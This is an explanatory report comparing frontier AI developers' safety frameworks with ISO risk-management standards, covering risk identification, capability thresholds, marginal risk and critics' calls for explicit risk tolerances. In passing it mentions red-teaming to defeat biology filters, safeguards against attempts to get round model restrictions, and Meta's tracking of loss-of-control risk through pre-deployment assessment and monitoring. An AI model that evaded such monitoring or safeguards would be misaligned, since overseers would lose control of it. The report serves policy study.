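The general standards offer little help with method. More specific ones describe techniques such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. They also describe hazard and operability studies, in which a team asks what would happen if each part of a design behaved differently from the plan. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such techniques work for frontier AI, especially for discovering new risks. A standard that merely told developers to use them would therefore be premature.

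The frameworks have methods of their own, such as threat modelling, in which staff work out how someone could use a model to cause a particular harm. In its 2025 framework, Meta mapped the possible routes to each catastrophe and used workshops with outside experts to look for new ones. xAI divided making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, which lets its staff ask where a model would help most.

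Companies also use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Some use it both to find new risks and to test safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues accept that one technique can serve several purposes, but recommend that companies explain how they use it to identify risks. For instance, an exercise that tries to defeat a filter on biology questions is unlikely to uncover risks in other fields.

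Risk management standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Most company frameworks leave their definition implicit. OpenAI counts marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. Two companies could therefore report different risks for similar models only because they define risk differently.

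Google DeepMind (2025) added more detail to its framework about how it systematically identifies risks in September 2025, shortly before the memo was published. In the current version, staff consider a wide range of risks, using internal lists and outside research, and continue to check whether new areas need attention. This version is closer to ISO 31000 than the one Ziosi and colleagues read. But the detailed thresholds still cover four areas, and the company promises only to update its approach "as appropriate" when it finds another.

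### Analysing the risks

Under ISO 31000, analysts consider how likely a harm is, what its consequences would be, how uncertain their estimates are and how well the existing controls work. They should use several methods, because one method may miss what another finds. Company safety frameworks rely mostly on model evaluations, sometimes with threat modelling or forecasts.

The most useful addition in company frameworks is a system of early warnings. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, for example, staff first look for signs that a model may have a dangerous ability, and test the model in depth only if they find some. Guide 51 covers risk analysis in detail but has no equivalent system.

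Google DeepMind has developed the idea further. It sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before reaching a critical level of capability. It also checks new versions after later rounds of training, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. Staff repeat the full assessment if a version is much more capable and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for thinking the model acceptable. This avoids the time and expense of fully assessing every version, but it depends on the initial checks detecting the right changes.

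Several companies also test models with extra tools. A language model may fail at a task on its own but complete it when software lets it run code, search the web and correct its mistakes. Testing the model alone would then underestimate what a user could achieve with it. Google DeepMind tries to supply suitable tools and computing power in its tests, and METR found commitments to draw out a model's full abilities in seven of the twelve policies. Ziosi and colleagues had not seen this approach in earlier standards on AI risk management.

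The standards require analysts to turn their results into an estimate of likelihood or severity. Few frameworks explain how a company does this. For example, a model might solve 70% of a set of hacking problems, but analysts cannot tell from that score alone how many attacks would follow the model's release or how much damage they would do. Frameworks also rarely explain how staff combine the results of several tests.

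Ziosi and colleagues recommend making this link explicit, using other methods besides model evaluations, and always checking whether existing safeguards work. In 2025, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI already considered their safeguards at this stage, but not all companies did.

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but it must first examine systematically how the differences could create hazards. AI companies also reuse evidence from earlier models, but the memo could not establish whether they made the same check. Google DeepMind's current test for new versions comes close to this check, because staff ask whether the change in capability undermines the earlier justification.

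Anthropic's Risk Reports are the largest change since the memo. They cover the model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards in use, and use these to assess the overall risk. This is much closer to analysis in the ISO sense than a set of test scores is. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its analysis may be more complete than before, but outsiders will find it harder to predict the outcome.

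### Two meanings of "evaluation"

AI safety researchers usually use "evaluation" to mean model evaluation, the testing of a model. Standards writers use it to mean risk evaluation, the step in which an organisation compares the risk it has analysed with its risk criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Testing whether a model can write working malware is a model evaluation, which in ISO's terms is part of risk analysis. Deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards is what ISO calls risk evaluation. A company could have excellent tests and still have no clear way of making that decision.

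Capability thresholds make it easy to confuse tests with decisions. When a test result triggers safeguards, the people who set the threshold have already made most of the decision. Google DeepMind's current terms are clearer, because it calls the tests "early warning evaluations" and the decision "risk acceptance determination".

Risk evaluation under ISO 31000 can lead to many outcomes, such as doing nothing more, looking for ways to reduce the risk, gathering more evidence or keeping existing controls. Company frameworks are usually narrower and more specific. Meta's 2025 framework linked its thresholds to stopping development, withholding the model or releasing it. Anthropic's 2025 framework also allowed for more testing if the company could not show that a model was below a threshold.

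Specific options make a company's behaviour easier to predict, and Ziosi and colleagues recommend setting them out in advance. They also recommend recording who took part in the decision, what information they used and how they dealt with weak evidence. The standards require organisations to document risk evaluations and have them validated at the right level. Under several frameworks, the results went to senior managers, but there were few details of how those managers decided.

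Guide 51 adds that an organisation should evaluate a risk both before and after it applies safeguards. The first evaluation helps it choose the safeguards, and the second helps it decide whether to go ahead. Few of the frameworks made this distinction in 2025, although Microsoft's did. The distinction has since become more common. Google DeepMind now assesses risk at both points, and Meta reports that it tested its Muse Spark model before and after adding safeguards.

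### Reducing the risks and judging what remains

Company safety frameworks include measures for AI that rarely appear in AI standards such as ISO/IEC 23894. Examples are training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering misuse, using several layers of defence and releasing a model in stages so that others have time to prepare.

Guide 51 has a general order of priority: make the design safe, then add guards and protective devices, then inform users. This order is harder to apply to a foundation model because the safest design would lack the dangerous ability, but that ability may also be useful for legitimate work, such as finding and fixing security flaws. Most of the frameworks' measures act more like guards around a model that keeps the ability.

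The standards set out a fuller procedure than the company frameworks do. An organisation justifies its choice of safeguards, plans how to introduce them, checks whether they work and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation does more to reduce it. Companies may do all this internally, but few of them described it in 2025. OpenAI was an exception, with a framework that describes how it selects safeguards and judges whether they are sufficient.

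None of the twelve companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's restrictions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits OpenAI with clear aims, such as resisting these attempts and detecting harmful use, but even OpenAI set no numerical targets. Promises about computer security were more precise, perhaps because security teams can draw on decades of established practice. Amazon, for example, named the encryption standards it uses.

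Companies now give residual risk more attention than they did in the memo's sample. Meta and Microsoft already considered it in 2025, and Microsoft weighed it against a model's benefits. Google DeepMind now assesses it whenever a model reaches one of its tracked or critical levels. At a critical level, the company also prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. It acknowledges that these assessments often involve subjective judgement. It requires the safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, not for internal use.

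Google DeepMind has also raised its security requirements for models that people could misuse. The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update.

The newest frameworks have moved away from one recommendation by Ziosi and colleagues, that companies specify which safeguards apply at each level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues gave Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as an example. Anthropic now relies more on making a strong argument for safety when one is needed, although it still promises to keep or improve its existing protections against misuse for known biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind may also choose some safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level.

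Choosing safeguards late does not conflict with ISO 31000, which places risk treatment after risk evaluation. The main reason to choose early is accountability, because a company that names its safeguards before it has a finished product to sell will find it harder to settle for weaker ones later. But nobody can be sure which safeguards will work against abilities that models do not have yet. A company could address both concerns by setting the minimum result its safeguards must achieve early and leaving the choice of technique open.

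### One cyber finding in both processes

In this invented example, a company gives a new model ordinary hacking tools and tests it on a copy of a well-defended corporate network. The model breaks in without human help in 6 of 20 attempts.

Under a typical framework, staff run this test because the model has done unusually well on a simpler one. The company has set a capability threshold for attacks on well-defended networks, and its experts conclude that the model has reached that threshold. The company therefore tightens security around the weights, blocks dangerous requests and gives full access only to trusted security firms. Its staff test these safeguards, and senior managers decide whether to release the model.

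Under ISO 31000, the 30% success rate is only one part of the analysis. The analysts also need to know who would misuse the model, whether those people could have managed the attack without it, how real networks differ from the copy and how often the existing controls would stop them. They might make the following estimate:

- 50 groups a year would attempt an attack that they could not otherwise carry out;
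- the existing controls would stop 80% of them, leaving 10 attempts;
- 30% of those would succeed, as in the test, giving 3 break-ins a year.

The analysts then estimate the damage from each break-in, and managers compare the result with the company's risk criteria. If they find the risk too high, the company might add stricter access rules. If the controls then stopped 96% of attempts, 2 would remain, and the expected number of break-ins would fall to 0.6 a year. Managers would still have to decide whether to accept that residual risk.

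This second process produces an estimate that people can compare with other risks and with the model's benefits, but only the success rate comes from testing the model. The figure of 50 groups is a guess, and if the true number were 500, there would be ten times as many break-ins. The framework doesn't rely on that guess, but it leaves the remaining risk unclear. A company could use both, taking action when the model reaches the threshold and using the estimate to check roughly whether the action was enough.

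OpenAI followed the first route in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on tests of the unreleased model Astra and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company reached its August conclusion by comparing the model's abilities with a threshold and taking a cautious view of the uncertainty, not by estimating how many attacks the model would cause.

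### How much of the process do the frameworks cover?

Unlike Ziosi and colleagues, SaferAI graded the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four groups, with each group counting for a quarter of the total. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

A company received 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% if its commitment was moderately developed but had important gaps, and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores. SaferAI published its reasoning for each of the 780 results, so readers can check individual judgements.

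Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Highest company score | Score with all the best practices |
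|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying each other, especially on governance. Banks and aviation companies have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies do not need to invent them. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Analysis and evaluation had the lowest combined score, possibly because nobody has developed good methods for frontier AI yet. SaferAI offers this explanation cautiously, and it fits the distinction that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes between unsettled science and poor implementation.

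The scores also support the memo's finding about open-ended risk identification. Nine companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. Measures against losing control of an AI system had a median score of 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Some of the best practices came from companies that were not leading developers. Naver promised to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. NVIDIA committed to regular safety drills, and G42 committed to annual external audits. These commitments may show that the leading developers could do more, but SaferAI also suggests that ambitious promises may be easier to make for companies that face less pressure to carry them out.

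### How far to trust the scores

The scoring criteria are based on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which draws on practices from other high-risk industries and which three of the study's six authors also helped write. They describe the criteria as an aspiration, so a score of 34% shows how close a company comes to an ideal, not that it manages a third of its risks. SaferAI scored only AI companies, so the results do not show how an airline's or a nuclear operator's public documents would have scored on the same criteria.

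A practice that works for aircraft may not work as well for AI. An airline knows what its aircraft are for and can learn from a long record of accidents, whereas a foundation model has many uses and there is no such record for its worst possible harms. SaferAI argues that this makes planning ahead more important. That is a good reason to want thorough frameworks, but it is not evidence that each of the 65 criteria reduces the risk from AI.

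The study also covers companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a company with good internal practices could score badly because it publishes little, while another could score well and break its promises. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and tests, despite its commitment to share evaluation results. Companies also earn credit for having a process regardless of its quality. For example, a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

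Some rankings depend on what the assessors counted. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. This is a reason to read the published explanation for G42's score, though it does not make the score wrong.

Finally, the scores apply to older texts. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since changed how they analyse risk. Anthropic would probably score higher for linking tests to an overall level of risk in its Risk Reports, but would probably score lower for its weaker promise to pause, so the net effect is uncertain.

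## How does each community decide that a risk is too high?

SaferAI's study found fewer good practices to copy in risk analysis and evaluation than in any other area, and this is also where the two communities differ most. Standards writers expect an organisation to set a limit in advance, usually on the likelihood and severity of harm, and then compare its estimated risk with that limit. Safety researchers have mostly set limits on what a model can do, without stating how much risk a model at that limit would pose.

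### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives can be anything an organisation wants to achieve, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC Guide 51 define risk by the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding model that could also help criminals write malware. Under ISO 31000, its managers start from the company's objectives. If these include growth, a delayed release is a risk, and so is a lawsuit. Harm to strangers counts only as far as it affects those objectives. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that a related standard, IEC 31010, describes risk-bearing capacity, which is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A rich company could stay within that capacity while exposing other people to serious harm.

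Under Guide 51, the managers have to estimate who could be hurt, how badly and how likely the harm is. The company's revenue is not part of this estimate. Benefits matter later, when someone decides how much risk is tolerable.

The Guide 51 definition suits catastrophic harm better, because most of the victims would be outside the company. But it is harder to apply, because the developer must estimate both probability and severity.

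Under either definition, the organisation needs risk criteria to judge the result against. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends that it consider how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to keep those measurements consistent, and how to handle risks that combine or follow one another. The criteria need not be numerical. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives non-numerical examples, such as requiring the best available technology or the consent of the people affected.

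### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

This limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours (about 1,142 years of continuous flight). Dividing that target among an assumed 100 types of fatal failure gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each type.

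The number of accidents the overall target allows depends on how many aircraft are flying. If 10,000 were in the air at all times, they would fly 87.6 million hours a year, and the target would allow almost nine accidents a year. An AI company that promised no more than one catastrophe in a billion would likewise have to say whether it meant a billion conversations, users or hours of operation.

The UK nuclear industry treats the risk that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. According to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US regulators use the same two figures for different events. They require the risk of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the risk of a large release of radioactivity to stay below 1 in a million.

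Nuclear engineers estimate such small risks by dividing a possible accident into steps and estimating the probability of each, because disasters are too rare to count. For example, if a pump fails once in 100 times it is needed, and an independent backup also fails once in 100, both will fail together once in 10,000. Engineers can test pumps, so part of the estimate rests on good data.

Industries and countries agree less about the acceptable risk of accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. AI safety researchers worry most about events of this size, so they have no single established figure to borrow.

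Behrens and Özcan also compared who sets the limits in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within it. Frontier AI companies have mostly done both jobs themselves. Those that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but could choose whether to define these by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in some other way.

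### As low as reasonably practicable

When a risk falls between the two UK nuclear limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a plant's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, between the two limits. If a £2 million cooling system would halve that risk, the operator would probably have to install it. But it could refuse a £2 billion rebuild that reduced the risk by only 1%. The operator can refuse a measure only if the cost is far out of proportion to the benefit, not just slightly higher.

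Behrens and Özcan report that the UK's nuclear regulator relies more on this principle than on numerical limits, and judges each plant individually. This lets the regulator account for local conditions, but makes its decisions harder to predict. Koessler and colleagues note that critics have called the principle vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation.

Capability thresholds do not usually create this continuing duty. If a model scores just below a threshold, the company's framework may not require the safeguards attached to that threshold. ALARP would still require the company to adopt any that are cheap.

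### Why safety researchers chose capability thresholds

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a company can test a model's abilities before release, whereas how much harm the model will cause depends on many things outside the company.

That harm is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to draw on, and the worst possible disasters have never happened. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on hostile groups and society's weak points. Researchers also don't understand well how AI systems work and why they fail, so they may overlook some routes to harm completely.

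Attackers cause a further problem because, unlike equipment such as pumps, they adapt to safeguards. A criminal who finds one method blocked will try another, so the success rate of last year's attacks may be a poor guide to next year's.

Regulators also set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easy to measure but is an even less direct sign of danger than capability. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

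### What a capability threshold leaves out

Capability is only one part of risk. Suppose two models are equally good at planning an attack on a water company, so both reach the same capability threshold. If one is available to 300 vetted security firms and anyone can download the other, an attack is much more likely with the second. Severity also depends on the target. An attack on a company with manual controls may cause a short interruption, while the same attack elsewhere could leave a city without clean water.

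Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely this was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if society's defences would stop most attacks, or too loose if millions of people gain access to a more modest ability.

Thresholds that leave out likelihood and severity are also hard to compare. In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether similar levels for different dangers, such as weapons and automated AI research, represented similar amounts of risk. A company could therefore spend heavily on reducing one danger while accepting a much larger risk from another.

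Companies rarely explained why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic was among the most open about this, and said it loosely modelled its former AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. That model explains why the policy had levels, but not how much risk was acceptable at each one.

The frameworks also differ from each other in how they define risk levels and how much safety margin they leave between test results and thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some companies commit to deleting a model's weights in certain cases, while others would only pause development. Two companies with similar-sounding thresholds may therefore be accepting quite different risks.

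### From a stated tolerance to a test score

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Siméon Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, propose a way to connect capability tests to risk. They ask a developer to begin by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. One example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

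The developer then turns this tolerance into pairs of measurements:

- a **key risk indicator** measures the danger, for example by the share of a set of hacking tasks that the model completes;
- a **key control indicator** measures the safeguards, for example by the share of attempted attacks that they stop.

If the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a matching value. A risk model, which sets out the steps from a capability to a harm, connects the two. Experts estimate how likely each step is, ideally with the help of measurements.

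The figures in this example are invented. Experts estimate the yearly chance that a model without safeguards would enable damage to infrastructure. This chance rises with the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. For simplicity, we assume that stopping half of the attempts halves the chance of damage.

| Hacking tasks completed | Yearly chance of damage without safeguards | Attempts to stop for a 10% tolerance | Attempts to stop for a 1% tolerance |
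|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | None | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 98.75% |

With a score of 60%, the chance of damage without safeguards is 40%. Safeguards that stop three-quarters of attempts reduce that chance to 10%, which is just within the higher tolerance. To meet the 1% tolerance, safeguards could let through only one attempt in 40.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the company's best safeguards stop only half of all attempts, a 10% tolerance lets it accept at most a 20% chance before safeguards. The model that completes 60% of the tasks is then too dangerous. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would require the company to pause development until its safeguards improved. Campos and his co-authors expect this situation to be common, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can more easily control how capable their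 models are.

This method shows outsiders how much risk a company accepts, which a capability threshold alone would not do, because a threshold set at 60% of the tasks would look the same whether the company tolerated a 10% or a 1% chance of damage. The method's weak point is the second column of the table, because no one can measure the chance of damage directly. If the true figure for the middle row were 80% instead of 40%, safeguards that stopped 75% of attempts would leave a 20% chance of damage, double the stated tolerance.

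Koessler and colleagues would give these estimates less power for this reason, letting them inform decisions but not settle them until the methods improve. They recommend that companies set limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They also warn that a strict limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could respond by checking the figures, or by asking different experts to estimate separate steps so that no one can easily steer the final result.

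Both groups of researchers think regulators have the best claim to set the limit, because the public bears the risk. In the meantime, Campos and his co-authors want companies to publish their own risk tolerance, since companies already choose one implicitly when they decide which safeguards are enough.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Some companies assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, instead of total risk. In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Meta covered only "net new" risks.

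Measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, makes sense because removing instructions from a chatbot will protect few people if criminals can already find them in a library. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but they want companies to express it as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks, for instance, is far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

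Whether a risk is judged too high depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) found that developers used different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The same model could add a great deal of risk compared with the tools of 2021 and almost none compared with a competitor's model from last month.

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a company starts with one model and then releases five more, each 10% riskier than the one before. The last is about 61% riskier than the original. A company that allowed an increase of up to 15% over its previous model would approve all five. If it had kept the original model as its baseline, it would have stopped at the second release, which was 21% riskier.

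Comparisons with competitors can have the same effect across the industry, because each company can point to the others' models to show that its own adds little risk, while the total keeps rising. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might even count the models it expects its rivals to release, and so behave recklessly because it assumes they will.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date makes gradual increases in risk visible, but the comparison becomes less useful for judging a single release as other tools improve. A company could report comparisons with both an older baseline, to track the total increase, and a recent one, to show what the new model changes.

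European transport regulation uses a stricter comparison, known by its French initials, GAMAB. A new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves, but only towards greater safety. If a new railway signalling system is safer than the old one, the next system has to match it. Under this rule, the company in the example could not have released even its first model.

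The rule would be difficult to apply to foundation models. A new signalling system does the same job as the old one and usually replaces it, whereas a new model may do things that no earlier model could, and people may keep using the older models. The rule also depends on the existing level of risk being acceptable, and no public body has decided that it is for AI.

### Critics who want firmer limits

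Critics with very different views of AI have objected to the way companies set thresholds. One critique is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, but the three writers speak only for themselves.

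In their essay, Collman and his co-authors reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or explained how it would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and prepared for those. According to the essay, this implied that everything else was safe enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and his co-authors reply that a company that understands a danger poorly should widen its estimate rather than leave the danger out.

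They also object to how companies use test results. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, since users may later find a better way to draw the ability out. The frameworks made little allowance for this error. Collman and his co-authors want companies to publish figures for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept, even if some are guesses.

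They believe that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptably high. Readers who doubt this can still accept their narrower point that a company which calls a risk acceptable should say how large it thinks the risk is. Some of their evidence is out of date because they used OpenAI's December 2023 framework and early 2025 versions of the others. Several companies have since added harmful manipulation or misalignment to their frameworks, and Anthropic's Risk Reports now assess the overall risk from its models. Covering more dangers does not answer their main objection, which is about dangers that nobody has listed.

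The other critique comes from safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organisations are replacing established limits with weaker, vaguer ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. They regard talk of existential risk as speculative and think it has helped technologists take over decisions that belong to the public.

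They base this argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. A company that writes its own capability thresholds is both estimating the risks and deciding which ones to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how AI companies use engineering terms. In safety engineering, a safety case must show that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use. They criticise Google DeepMind's early framework for using safety cases to help set that limit. They also argue that a promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" cannot be verified unless the company defines the term and gives a probability.

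For comparison, they give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems such as emergency shutdown equipment. The lowest level requires the equipment to reduce a risk by a factor of at least 10, and the highest by at least 10,000. In the invented example above, safeguards that stopped 75% of attacks would reduce the risk by a factor of only 4, too little for even the lowest level. The comparison shows how far apart the two fields' expectations could be, but it is imperfect because these levels describe how often equipment fails when needed, not how well it resists someone trying to defeat it.

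Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military and other safety-critical uses, where their argument is strongest. Selecting military targets and running power stations are already subject to strict limits, and a foundation model's good score on a general capability test does not show that it meets them. The argument is weaker for general-purpose chatbots, which had no established limits that a frontier framework could weaken. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that safety can be judged only for a specific use, but that does not settle who should judge the model itself before anyone knows all its uses.

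Both critiques call for someone to state how much risk is acceptable, but they differ on who should do it. Collman and his co-authors ask the companies to publish their figures, or at least show them to auditors and regulators with the power to stop the work. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set the limit.

### Would the numbers be false precision?

The usual reply to these critics is that precise probabilities would suggest knowledge that nobody has. If an expert guesses that a model adds a 0.3% yearly risk of a biological attack, the decimal point makes the guess look like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want and make it look credible.

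There are no reliable failure rates for language models from which to build up an estimate, so no one could show that a model causes less than one catastrophe in a billion hours. This is a strong objection to copying aviation's limits, but a weaker one to rough estimates. A company can give a range instead of a single figure, and a range may be enough to rule out some decisions.

Suppose experts think the yearly chance of serious damage is about 2%, but that it could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. A company with a limit of 1 in a million would exceed it even on the most optimistic estimate, which is 2,000 times the limit. If the limit were 10%, the company would meet it on the central estimate but not on the most cautious one. Its risk criteria should therefore specify in advance how sure it must be that the risk is below the limit.

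Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm from cyberattacks without AI, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. It then estimates how AI changes each part of an attack, using indicators such as a model's performance on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. It combines these estimates in a Bayesian network, a map of how the probability of one event depends on others. Drawing repeatedly from the network produces a spread of possible results.

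This model puts into practice much of what Campos and his co-authors proposed, because it connects test scores to expected harm. It also shows how much each factor contributes to the increase in harm and to the uncertainty about it. That helps with false precision, since readers can see which guesses matter most and researchers can work on those first.

The model compares estimates from human experts with estimates from language models, but the two could agree and still be wrong. A better test would be to compare the model's forecasts with the attacks that follow. This is possible for common cybercrime, where there are many incidents to count. It is much harder for a biological attack or a loss of control over AI, where a single event could be the catastrophe that the limit was meant to prevent.

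## Which harms should the rules cover?

A company can set a limit only for a risk it has decided to assess, and the two communities choose those risks differently. Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on a short list of possible catastrophes, such as biological attacks. Risk management standards give organisations a procedure for finding harms of any size. The European standards for the AI Act must also cover fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination.

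### How a risk gets onto a company's list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's earlier framework in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI. Both companies publish the criteria a risk must meet to be included. The criteria are similar, partly because OpenAI drew on Meta's earlier framework.

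| Test | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" | The same for a catastrophe, with at least one scenario that staff can simulate |
| Measurable | Staff can find or build tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | No separate test |
| Severe or catastrophic | A plausible threat "would create severe harm" | The effects are "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" |
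| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools but no frontier AI | The same, but with no general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | The same in almost identical words |

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The current text dates from April 2025 and may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI still applied the existing one in *Path to Astra* in September.

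A risk can fail these tests for reasons other than its size. OpenAI puts help with nuclear and radiological weapons in a second group, Research Categories, for risks that do not meet all five tests. It says these risks either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously or do not cause harm directly. Only the first reason plausibly applies to nuclear weapons, so they are off the main list because the risk is hard to measure.

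Meta's framework covers loss of control of AI, although Meta acknowledges that many of the resulting harms may be impossible to foresee, which makes it difficult to trace a path to each one. Meta instead tracks failures in two safeguards, its ability to assess a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in use. It assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended.

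Neither list is permanent. Meta looks for new catastrophes through workshops with experts, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses, but anything it finds must still pass all four tests. Meta accepts that gradual or partly repairable harms may be serious, but leaves them to other processes within the company.

### Looking for harm without a list

ISO 31000 has no minimum size for a harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that the risk management standards cover effects on individuals, communities, groups and vulnerable populations, as well as ordinary sources of risk such as data and working practices.

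A bank might build a loan adviser on a language model. Staff who followed this procedure would consider which customers the adviser might serve badly, such as people writing in a second language, and how the bank would find out. The model developer's frontier safety framework would not cover poor loan advice to individual customers, because it addresses risks such as biological attacks and loss of control.

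A developer could follow the open procedure carefully and still overlook biological weapons if nobody on its team knew enough biology to think of them. A short list guarantees that someone at least considers the dangers on it.

### The case for putting catastrophes first

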